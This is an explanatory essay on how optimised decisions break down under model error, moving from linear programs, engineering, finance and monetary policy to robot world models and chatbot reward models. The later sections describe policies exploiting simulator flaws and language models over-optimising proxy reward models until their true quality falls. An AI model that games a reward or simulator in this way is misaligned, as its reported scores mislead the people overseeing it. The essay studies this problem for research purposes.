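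Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first had to decide which coefficients could be wrong. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem, whereas −8.598819 is probably a measurement or a forecast. As they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002), they treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact, along with every fraction with a denominator of up to 100. They treated all other coefficients as uncertain. They then solved each problem as given, randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01 per cent, and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints.

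In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of the constraint's right-hand side. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) adds that the violation exceeded 100 per cent in 6 of those 13 and reached 210,000 per cent in the worst, PILOT4. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2017) reports that the number of severely affected problems rises to 27 with errors of 1 per cent.

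Another constraint in PILOT4 shows how this can happen. It requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4, and at the optimal solution the sum is

104,958.3 − 104,934.9 = 23.4

The first number has a coefficient of exactly 1, while the second is the sum of seven terms with uncertain coefficients. If all seven coefficients are 0.1 per cent larger than stated, the second number grows by 104.9, and the constraint misses its target by about 450 per cent. (The 2002 paper gives the error as 0.01 per cent, but the arithmetic works only with 0.1.) If the errors are instead random and independent, the constraint still fails half the time, and 18 per cent of the time it fails by more than 150 per cent.

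The study doesn't show that anyone's plan failed. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski inferred the uncertainty from how the numbers looked, and a collection of problems for testing solvers may contain more awkward ones than ordinary practice does. A violated constraint also isn't always a disaster, since a company can sometimes buy what it lacks. Roos and den Hertog criticise the assumption that every constraint must hold in every case.

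The fragility was mostly avoidable. For errors of up to 0.1 per cent, a solution that satisfies the constraints under all such errors costs less than 1 per cent more than the cost calculated for the original solution. That calculated cost was therefore almost achievable, but not with the plan the solver returned. For errors of up to 1 per cent, some of these safer solutions cost up to 10 per cent more.

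### An antenna and a truss

The 2002 paper also contains two engineering designs. The first is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the combined signal is close to 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible elsewhere. Real hardware cannot reproduce the weights exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated each design 100 times with random errors in the weights. The table gives the largest unwanted signal.

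| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Allows for random errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |

An error of 0.1 per cent makes the unwanted signal hundreds of times stronger than the wanted one was supposed to be. No ring contributes more than π times its weight, so errors of 0.1 per cent can produce a signal of 536 only if the sizes of the 40 weights add up to at least 170,000. The optimal design therefore uses enormous signals that almost exactly cancel.

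The second design is a truss, a frame of thin bars that should bend as little as possible under a given load. A different load, 1 per cent as large, can deform the optimal truss 17 times as much as the intended load does, measured by compliance. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so the truss is about 170,000 times more flexible under the small load. This happens because the optimisation minimised compliance only for the load in the model. A truss designed for a range of small extra loads as well was only 0.24 per cent more flexible than the optimal truss under the intended load.

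Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose both examples to promote a method that deals with such errors, so the examples are not a random sample of engineering problems. But nobody designed either objective to make the problem fragile. The fragility arose simply from optimizing for a clean signal or a stiff frame.

### Portfolios

Mean-variance optimisation chooses how much to invest in each asset by trading expected return against variance. Investors usually judge the resulting portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return in excess of cash divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The optimisation requires the expected return of every asset, which is hard to estimate from past data. If an asset's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, an estimate of its expected return from ten years of data has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which is larger than most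 assets' expected return in excess of cash.

Richard Michaud argued in 1989 that the optimiser magnifies these errors, because it gives too much weight to assets whose returns are overestimated or whose risk is underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse, and correlations between assets make it worse.

Suppose two funds each have a true expected return of 5 per cent above cash and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. An investor estimates 6 per cent for the first fund and gets everything else right. Because the funds move almost together, buying the first and selling the second seems to earn the difference with little risk. For every 100 euros, the optimal portfolio buys 227 euros of the first fund and sells 127 euros of the second short. The investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 but gets 0.22, while an equal split would have given 0.25. With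 ten years of data, the estimated difference between two such funds has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so an error of 1 point is small.

The gap grows with the number of assets, even without correlations. The next table gives average annual Sharpe ratios for ten uncorrelated assets, each with a true expected return of 5 per cent above cash and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The investor knows the risks exactly and estimates only the returns.

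| Years of data | Promised | Delivered | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With ten years of data, the portfolio achieves about two fifths of its predicted performance. Even with a century of data, it does worse than ignoring the data and splitting the money equally.

This comparison is unfair to the optimiser, because equal weights are exactly right when all the assets are equally good. Real assets differ in their returns, so optimisation could improve on equal weights. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two on real returns in 2009 and found that none of the optimised strategies they tested was consistently better than equal weighting. These strategies included minimum-variance portfolios, which rely only on estimates of risk.

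### A distillation column

The standard example of a system that responds strongly in some directions and weakly in others is a high-purity distillation column, which Sigurd Skogestad, Manfred Morari and John Doyle analysed in the 1980s. A column separates a liquid mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. Operators can change the reflux, which is liquid returned to the top, and the boil-up, which is vapour sent up from the bottom. In scaled units, the long-run effects on the share of the light component are

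top = 0.878 × reflux − 0.864 × boil-up

bottom = 1.082 × reflux − 1.096 × boil-up

Raising the reflux alone by 1 moves both compositions by about 1, but raising both flows by 1 moves the top composition by only 0.014 and the bottom by −0.014. Unfortunately, the second change is the one that makes both products purer. The condition number, which is the ratio of the strongest response to the weakest, is about 142.

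Now suppose the reflux changes by 1 per cent more than the controller specifies and the boil-up by 1 per cent less. The top then moves by 0.031, more than twice the intended amount. The bottom moves by 0.008 in the wrong direction, so the heavy product becomes less pure.

Feedback eventually corrects such mistakes, but the compositions can first move far from their targets. If the model were exact, a controller that inverts it would bring each composition smoothly to its target without disturbing the other. With flow errors of 20 per cent in opposite directions, the loop is still stable, so a test of stability alone would not reveal a problem. But if the operator asks for the top to rise by 1 and the bottom to stay where it is, both rise by about 6 before they settle.

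Sometimes this kind of sensitivity comes from the system rather than the optimiser. Lee and colleagues point out that some systems with large condition numbers lack robustness under any controller. The engineer then has to change the system, for example by choosing different actuators, because no better policy exists.

### Monetary policy

Central banks can also treat their task as an optimal control problem. The state is the economy and the action is the interest rate. Orphanides and Williams (2008), in *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated a small model from American data for 1968 to 2004. The cost was

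variance of inflation + 4 × variance of unemployment + variance of interest rate changes

with inflation measured from its target and unemployment from its natural rate.

In this model, today's inflation depends partly on the inflation people expect. The optimal policy assumes rational expectations, meaning people know the model and the policy and forecast accordingly. Orphanides and Williams ran the same policy in an economy where people forecast with a statistical model that they re-estimate every quarter. The parameter κ sets how much weight people give to recent data. The benchmark value, 0.02, is like using the last 25 years of data.

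They also tested a simple rule with two adjustable numbers. It raises the interest rate when forecast inflation is above target and lowers it when unemployment is too high. They tuned these numbers under rational expectations as well, so both policies relied on the same wrong assumption.

| κ | Cost of the optimal policy | Cost of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational expectations) | 6.65 | 6.97 |
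| 0.01 | 8.63 | 8.17 |
| 0.02 | 13.39 | 9.78 |
| 0.03 | 17.45 | 11.83 |

At the benchmark, the optimal policy costs twice what the model predicted, a disappointment of 6.74. The best achievable cost is unknown but can't be higher than the simple rule's 9.78, so the optimal policy's excess cost is at least 3.61. The simple rule would have cost only 5 per cent more than the optimal policy if the model had been right.

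The model error was modest by the usual statistical measure, with the typical error in people's inflation forecasts for the next quarter rising from 1.35 to 1.43 percentage points. But after a shock that raises inflation by 1.3 points, the optimal policy raises the interest rate by only about 0.3 points, because it relies on people understanding the policy and expecting inflation to fall. People who are learning from data see inflation stay high and raise their forecasts, which keeps it high. The simple rule responds more strongly and gives them less time to lose confidence.

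These results come from testing one model's optimal policy in another model, and nobody can say which κ describes real people. The ranking of the policies also depends on κ, and the optimal policy does best under rational expectations. The comparison still matters for practice because, as Orphanides and Williams note, central banks had recently become more interested in optimal control and begun to apply it to large models.

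### When the solver is the wrong model

An engineer can know the equations exactly and still optimise against a wrong model, because a computer usually solves differential equations in discrete steps. Leek and Eriksson, in *Accurate Simulation for Numerical Optimal Control*, demonstrate this with a system of two state variables:

dx/dt = [[0.2, −0.26], [1, 0]] x + (1, 0) u

The system's eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.5i, so without control the state oscillates and grows by about 10.5 per cent per unit of time. The task is to bring the state from (1, 1) to zero within 100 units of time, with a heavy penalty on control.

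They discretised the equations with the implicit Euler method, which computes each new state from the rate of change at the end of the step. For an eigenvalue λ and a step of length h, this multiplies the state by

1/(1 − hλ)

With h = 1, the multiplier has magnitude 1/1.03, so the state shrinks by about 3 per cent per step. The discretised system is stable, although the real one is not. Over 100 steps, an uncontrolled state would shrink to 5 per cent of its starting size in the optimiser's model but grow about 22,000-fold in reality.

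In the discretised equations, the state appeared to decay without control, and the objective penalised control heavily, so the optimiser applied almost none. When Leek and Eriksson fed its actions into an accurate simulation, the state diverged. The optimiser had found the right answer for the discretised equations, much as certainty equivalence did for a model of Recht's data centre in which some racks seemed to cool by themselves.

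The choice of step length doesn't look careless, since it gives about 13 points per oscillation. But the growth appears in the problem the optimiser solves only when the step is shorter than 0.77. Leek and Eriksson fixed this with a more accurate integration method, and the new solution applied strong control at the start.

They devised this example to make a point, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. It does show that the promised cost can't reveal them, because the optimiser computes that cost with the same faulty steps. An independent simulation can reveal them, but it must be set up carefully too. In their first check of the corrected solution, the simulation switched between control values at slightly wrong times. The simulated control signal was almost identical to the intended one, yet the state diverged. To get the right result, they had to restart the simulation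 at every change of control. The actions were fixed in advance, so no feedback corrected the small differences as the unstable system amplified them.

### What the fragile cases share

An optimal solution of a linear program normally lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow. The constraints that hold with equality there are called active, and any error in the wrong direction violates them. That alone is harmless, because if the terms in a constraint are about as large as its right-hand side, an error of 0.01 per cent causes a violation of about 0.01 per cent.

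These problems are fragile because large terms nearly cancel. In the PILOT4 constraint, the absolute values of the large terms add up to 104,934.9, about 4,500 times the right-hand side, so a relative error in those terms can grow by that factor when measured against the right-hand side. Large terms also nearly cancel in the antenna's weights, the bet of one fund against another and the flows in the distillation column. This is a form of ill-conditioning, which an engineer can check for before deployment by comparing the size of the terms with the size of their sum.

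Degeneracy is a different route to the same result. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2026) gives an example with a single variable. We want to make x as large as possible, subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and

0 · x ≥ 0

The second constraint always holds, so the best choice is x = 1. But if the true coefficient is negative instead of 0, even −0.000001, the constraint requires x to be at most 0, and the best achievable value drops from 1 to 0 however small the error is. Every value of x satisfies the original constraint with no slack, so only x = 0 is safe against an error in either direction.

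Real problems often have no feasible solution once their limits are tightened slightly. *On the behavior of Lagrange multipliers in convex and non-convex infeasible interior point methods* (2017) tightened the limits on every variable in 93 NETLIB problems by amounts as small as 10⁻⁸, which left 64 of them, including PILOT4, with no feasible solution. This can't be enough to explain fragility, because far fewer problems failed badly in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's test, which also left the equality constraints untouched.

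### Optimal policies that held up

In 77 of the 90 linear programs, errors of 0.01 per cent caused no constraint violation above 50 per cent, although this is a generous standard of robustness. The two-parameter interest rate rule was also optimised on the wrong model, but it lost much less than the fully optimal policy.

Sometimes one feature of the system determines whether the optimum is fragile. An online research notebook entry from 2011, *non-optimal outcomes of optimal solutions*, describes simulations of fisheries that follow an optimal harvesting policy. Some of the models included an Allee effect, meaning that a population below a certain size shrinks instead of recovering. In these models, overestimating one parameter by 5 per cent made many of the harvested populations crash, whereas few crashed without fishing. In models without an Allee effect, parameter errors had essentially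 no effect on the risk of extinction, because a depleted stock could grow back.

Even those more forgiving fisheries could crash if the errors in counting fish were large, because the policy had been computed as if the counts were exact. Assuming more randomness in population growth when computing the policy could compensate for these errors, even though they didn't come from population growth.

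## Do learned simulators and reward models in AI show the same gap?

In most of the cases so far, people chose the model's form and estimated only its parameters from data. AI researchers also train neural networks to be the entire model. Such a world model takes an image and an action and generates the images that should follow, so a policy can be trained or tested in generated video. The promised performance is the policy's score in that video.

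### How training finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, and a policy really succeeds a fraction s of the time. The world model shows a fraction f of its failures as successes, for example by letting the cup rise with the gripper after a missed grasp. It also shows a fraction m of the successes as failures. The promised success rate is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If m is zero and f is the same for every policy, the promise is too high, especially for weak policies, because they fail more often. But it still rises with s, so the best policy also looks best and nothing is lost by choosing it. The harm comes when the world model hides some kinds of failure better than others. Here are two policies with m = 0:

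| Policy | True success rate | Failures shown as successes | Promised success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grasp that sometimes misses the cup | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Quick, loose grasp | 40% | 60% | 76% |

Training in this world model favours the loose grasp, with a loss of 20 percentage points and a disappointment of 36. The algorithm repeats whatever scores well, without looking for errors, and a loose grasp that fails still scores 0.6 on average, while a visible miss scores nothing.

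*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training robot policies in a world model and gives two reasons why such errors build up. The world model generates each stretch of video from the end of the last one, so early mistakes carry into later stretches. Training also changes the policy, so its actions drift away from those in the recordings from which the world model learned how things move.

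### A game learned from recordings

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran into the problem with a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict a compressed version of the next screen and whether the player dies. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the network's version of the game.

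The network produces a range of possible next screens, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulator picks among them. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
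| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the two controllers with almost perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse than that. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the learned game never fire, so nearly every policy gets a perfect score and training has almost no differences in score to learn from. This is a simulator error, and it would make real scores fall short of those in the learned game even without any optimisation.

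In early experiments, some other controllers did exploit the simulator, moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made half-formed fireballs disappear. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

A higher temperature makes the learned game harder and its flaws harder to exploit reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the score in the real environment even exceeded the score in the learned game. But the learned-game score falls steadily as the temperature rises and doesn't show where the real score peaks, so finding the best temperature required test games in the real environment.

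### Forecasts for robot policies

Most recent work concerns robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers can check a world model by comparing how finished policies perform inside it with how they perform in the real environment, or in a conventional physics simulator that stands in for reality.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with a physics simulator in *GroundedDream*. Two world models, their own starting version and an existing one called Ctrl-World, systematically overestimated success, most of all for weak policies. In another test, they kept one policy fixed and moved the bowl it had to pick up, first within the range of positions in the world model's training data and then outside it. They also tested their world model after extra training to match the outcomes of recorded actions. Each figure is a success rate over 25 attempts.

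| Task and bowl position | Physics simulator | Starting world model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, new | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, new | 68% | 88% | 76% |

In the first task, the policy stopped working altogether, but the initial world model still predicted it would succeed a third of the time. The model's average error rose from 12 points at familiar positions to 28 at new ones.

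*DreamTrue* (2026) compares generated and simulated outcomes for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. For the baseline world model, the best-fitting line was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

Here, f in the formula above is about 9 per cent and m is about zero. The baseline turned some failures into successes but rarely did the reverse. The average error was 12.9 points, larger than this bias, and the paper's improved model reduced it to 7.1.

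Two smaller comparisons with real robots also suggest that world models are too optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier in both world models than on the real robot, though each policy had only five real attempts per task. *PAVXploreRL* (2026), which used ten episodes per task, reports that Ctrl-World often showed success when the real robot failed from the same starting image.

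In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows the robot lifting it. The training data are a likely explanation, because robot recordings are mostly of successful demonstrations.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, collected 484 action sequences that failed when run in a physics simulator. A publicly released model gave 79 per cent of these a value above the cut-off for success, and it ranked a success above a failure 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on altered demonstrations whose outcomes they had checked by running them. The share of failures above the cut-off fell to 30 per cent (38 per cent on average over four training runs), and the model ranked a success above a failure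 74 per cent of the time.

Less optimism alone would not have shown that the model had improved. On a set of longer tasks, it predicted failure for almost everything, and only 2.5 per cent of failures and fewer than 1 per cent of successes were above the cut-off.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, both on real robots and in an adapted version of Google's video generator. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The policies' ranking in the simulator closely matched their real ranking, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, the opposite of disappointment. Errors in the videos that make a good grasp fail could explain the low predictions, since the team found contact with small objects hard to simulate.

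*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. The test was relatively easy because the world model received each policy's recorded actions, so the policy never reacted to generated images. In *PlayWorld* (2026), where policies reacted to generated images, the correlation was 0.877.

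Forecasts can correlate strongly with real results and still be much too high. If every forecast were exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would be perfect. That may not matter for choosing among finished policies, but a company deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to sell also needs the forecasts themselves to be accurate.

### Training inside the world model

A forecast that is accurate for finished policies may be wrong for a policy trained on it. The studies so far suggest that such training usually helps anyway.

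Liu and colleagues trained policies in their world models and tested them on a real two-armed robot, with 200 attempts per policy over four tasks. The initial policy succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts. Training in the optimistic starting world model raised this to 39 per cent, and training in the corrected one raised it to 51 per cent. An optimistic world model can therefore improve a policy, which is consistent with the formula when f is similar for different kinds of failure.

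They also took the actions that policies had chosen inside the world models and replayed them in the physics simulator, to compare the two verdicts on whether the actions succeeded. In the starting world model, agreement rose from 63 before training to 80 after 50 rounds, on a scale up to 100. It should have fallen if training had mainly exploited the model's errors. This check covered one task and one training run, and the scale does not separate false successes from false failures.

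How much a policy gains depends on the world model's quality. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), policies gained 0.8 points on one group of tasks from training in a world model built without data from those tasks, 13.8 points when the model's training data included related material, and 33.4 points after fine-tuning on the tasks themselves. Jiang and colleagues compared two methods using the same amount of real data. An earlier method that treats the world model as an ordinary simulator raised average success from 40.5 to 50.9 per cent but achieved nothing on the longest tasks. Their own method, which starts some practice runs near the critical moments and updates the world model as the policy changes, reached 69.5 per cent overall and raised success on the longest tasks from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent.

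Hand-built simulators also contain errors, so a fair assessment of learned simulators compares the two. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that training in its world model led to better results on a real robot than training in a conventional simulator on three of four tasks.

A world model can also help without any training, by choosing among actions that a policy proposes. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), using the model to pick the best of eight proposals raised success from 65 to 77 per cent, and no task got worse. Choosing among eight reasonable proposals leaves little room to exploit the model's errors. But it can't help when all the proposals are poor, and success on tasks with new objects or movements stayed near zero.

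In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated video helps in choosing between actions. A second network, the reward model, scored five short action sequences from each of 384 starting positions. It picked the best one 30 per cent of the time without any video of the outcome, 33 per cent with generated video and 51 per cent with a recording of the real outcome. The generated video added little, but the reward model still chose wrongly about half the time with the real recording, so some of the error lay in the scoring.

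### Does learning without a model avoid the problem?

Model-free methods improve a policy by trial and error, without estimating the dynamics. The name can mislead, because Liu's and Jiang's teams both ran a model-free algorithm inside a learned simulator. Trial and error on the real system removes the simulator and its false forecasts, but the optimal policy is equally fragile whether a search finds it or an engineer computes it.

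Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed this gap with a discrete-time version of the example Doyle used to prove that LQG has no guaranteed margins. They tried 100,000 random policies, each with four parameters, and kept the one with the lowest cost.

| Policy | Cost | Stable range of gain ratios α | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
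| Best policy from the search | 148,900 | 0.963 to 1.006 | 0.40° |

The search ended with a policy whose cost was 8 per cent above the optimum, and an actuator 0.6 per cent too strong would still destabilise it. More samples would bring the policy closer to the optimum and shrink its margins further. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated each policy's cost exactly, so the search had none of the noise of real trials. On a real device, too, nothing would look wrong during training, but problems would start when the actuator changed slightly or someone copied the policy to another robot of the same type. Varying the actuator's strength at random during training widened the margins.

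Bernat, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The driver and the engineer*, with Doyle among the authors, compared certainty equivalence with a model-free method on a system whose state is fully observed:

x1(t+1) = (1 + θ) x1(t) + u(t) + w1(t)

x2(t+1) = x2(t) + u(t) + w2(t)

The cost is the average of x1² + x2² + u². The actuator pushes both variables equally, so it can change the difference between them only because they grow at different rates. When θ = 0.02, changing that difference takes a long time, and even the best policy has a high cost.

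With little data, certainty equivalence often produced unstable loops, and most of these loops had a promised cost lower than any policy could achieve. We can see why by assuming the engineer knows everything except θ. A policy u = k1x1 + k2x2 can stabilise the system only if k2 has the same sign as θ. The table gives the costs for noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the experiments.

| Estimated θ (true value 0.02) | Promised cost | Delivered cost |
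|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| 0.02 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| −0.02 | 6.9 | unbounded |

If θ were negative, x1 would shrink by itself and the loss would be low. The estimate with the wrong sign therefore gives the lowest predicted loss and a policy that is certain to fail. An estimate of twice the true value halves the predicted loss but leaves the policy almost optimal.

The model-free method came close to the best achievable cost, but it needed a stabilising policy to start from, and Bernat and colleagues chose its settings so that every run stayed stable. It also produced no estimate of the system, so an engineer who sees a high cost can't tell from it whether the algorithm is bad or the system is nearly uncontrollable.

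*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) tests controllers that balance a simulated pole on a cart. The researchers varied the height of the observed point on the pole and whether the policy received the point's exact position, depth images or ordinary colour images. Observing a lower point moves a zero of the system closer to its unstable eigenvalue, which makes control harder for any method. Reinforcement learning had more trouble with lower points and poorer images, and noise did more harm when the point was low. The same two factors governed the performance of controllers from a robust design method, so the difficulty came from the task.

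These results fit Hardt and Recht's view that reinforcement learning researchers take a risk when they assume perfect observation of the state. But perfect observation doesn't guarantee safety, as the shift register and Bernat's system both show.

### When the error is in the objective

Chatbot developers train reward models to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the chatbot to get high scores from these models. The chatbot's answer is known exactly, so no dynamics are involved, and the error is in the estimate of how good the answer is.

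Comparing reward models with people's judgements at scale would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of them to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

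As optimisation continued, the true reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The true reward, counted from its starting level, followed

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

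Larger proxies and more data gave higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward still rises on average as the proxy score rises, but by less. A fall requires another kind of error, such as a rare flaw that the proxy scores highly. Suppose the true reward and the noise each have variance 1, but 1 answer in 1,000 has a proxy score of 10 and a true reward of −2.

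| Answers per prompt | True reward, noise only | Promised reward, with the flaw | True reward, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 10.00 | −2.00 |

The flaw affects 0.1 per cent of answers, so it would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test. It hardly matters when there are 10 answers to choose from, but with 10,000, the selection process picks a flawed one almost every time.

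The effect persists without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits their results. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made things worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the distance from the original model as a budget and asks how large it should be for a given number of comparisons. The peak's location must depend on that number, so a stopping point that works for one dataset may be wrong for another.

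### Where the comparison with control breaks down

In both fields, an error that is harmless for most policies can become large for the policy that optimisation chooses. In the café example, where the baker overdid every change, optimising past a certain point also did harm. The cause there was feedback, which multiplied the same small error every day, so the cost grew without limit.

In Gao's experiments, one answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the true reward declines smoothly past its peak without collapsing at a boundary. Stopping the optimization earlier recovers the lost reward. The damaging error is also large where it occurs, unlike a 5 per cent error in an actuator.

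Robot world models are somewhere in between. Their errors feed back, because the policy acts on generated images and the next images depend on those actions. But most of the tests above last less than half a minute, and a success rate can't fall below zero. The gap is more like the one in the simulation lemma, where errors add up over a limited horizon, than the runaway growth of an unstable loop.

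## What makes decisions less dependent on the model, and what does that cost?

The shift register shows what robustness costs. If the café repeats a fraction β of today's deviation in tomorrow's order, the loop stays stable for gain ratios up to 1/β. With a correct model, the cost is

2 + (1 − β)/(1 + β)

| Fraction β | Tolerated excess strength | Cost with a correct model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
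| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.005 | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 2.053 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.333 | 17% |
| 0 | unlimited | 3 | 50% |

Most engineers would give up 2.6 per cent for a tolerance of 11 per cent. But plain optimisation returns β = 1, because it scores every policy on a single model and gives no weight to the possibility that the model is wrong. Several methods account for that possibility, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the error.

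### Designing for the worst model

Robust control and robust optimisation replace the single model with a set of models that the engineer considers possible. They choose the policy with the lowest worst-case cost:

min over policies [ max over models in the set of cost(policy, model) ]

Suppose the café knows only that α lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The delivered cost, 2 + (1 − αβ)/(1 + αβ), falls as αβ rises towards 1. The min-max solution is therefore β = 1/1.1 = 0.909, which puts the strongest actuator in the set at the edge of stability. The cost is 2.1 in the worst case and 2.048 if the model is right.

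However, an actuator 11 per cent too strong still destabilises this loop. The optimisation has again pushed the policy to the limit, which is now the edge of the set. The set is itself a model, so if an engineer draws it too tightly, the policy will be fragile despite its guarantee.

The small-gain theorem covers a wider class of errors. The true actuator is 1 + Δ times the assumed one, where Δ can include delays and other stable dynamics that the model leaves out. A signal that Δ adds travels round the rest of the loop and is multiplied by a factor T before it reaches Δ again. If |T| × |Δ| is below 1 at every frequency, the signal shrinks on every trip and the loop is stable. For the café's policy, |T| is largest for a constant signal, where it equals β/(1 − β). At β = 0.9 this is 9, so the loop is stable for every Δ smaller than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. H-infinity control is a family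 of design methods that keep the largest value of gains such as |T| low.

The theorem can greatly understate how much change a loop can tolerate. For the café, it guarantees stability only for changes of up to 11 per cent in either direction, although the loop would remain stable even if the actuator stopped working altogether.

Economists often describe the worst case as a game. In QuantEcon's *Robustness*, an online lecture, an imaginary opponent adds a disturbance w to the state and pays a penalty θ|w|² for doing so:

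J(x) = min over u, max over w of [ cost now + J(next state) − θ|w|² ]

The lecture's objective also discounts future costs. A lower θ lets the opponent do more damage, which makes the policy more cautious. The lecture describes a trade-off in which the policy performs less well when the model is right but is less sensitive to distortions of the model.

The shift register shows that a policy designed to withstand one kind of distortion can be more fragile to another. With a control penalty of ρ = 0.01, the ordinary optimal policy tolerates an actuator 10.5 per cent too strong, while the robust policy for θ = 4 tolerates only 8.8 per cent. The opponent can push the two deliveries apart, so differences between them matter more relative to the control penalty. The robust policy therefore copies today's delivery more closely, which makes it more vulnerable to a strong actuator.

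### Averaging over plausible models

Robotics researchers more often use domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's masses, friction and other parameters at random during training and look for the policy with the best average performance.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomization with certainty equivalence and robust control. Its simplest example is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the true value of a is 1.05 and the control penalty is 1,000. An engineer who estimates a = 1.01 computes the policy u = −0.0424x. Under this policy, the real system multiplies the state by 1.0076 at each step, so the state grows.

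Now suppose the engineer allows for any value of a between 0.96 and 1.06. The table compares three ways of using that range. Fujinami and colleagues define robust control by worst-case excess cost rather than the usual worst-case cost.

| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | 43.9 | unbounded |
| Lowest average cost | 0.082 | 55.5 | 123 |
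| Lowest worst-case excess cost | 0.088 | 58.5 | 117 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 0.124 | 76.0 | 115 |
| Best achievable | – | 43.9 | 112 |

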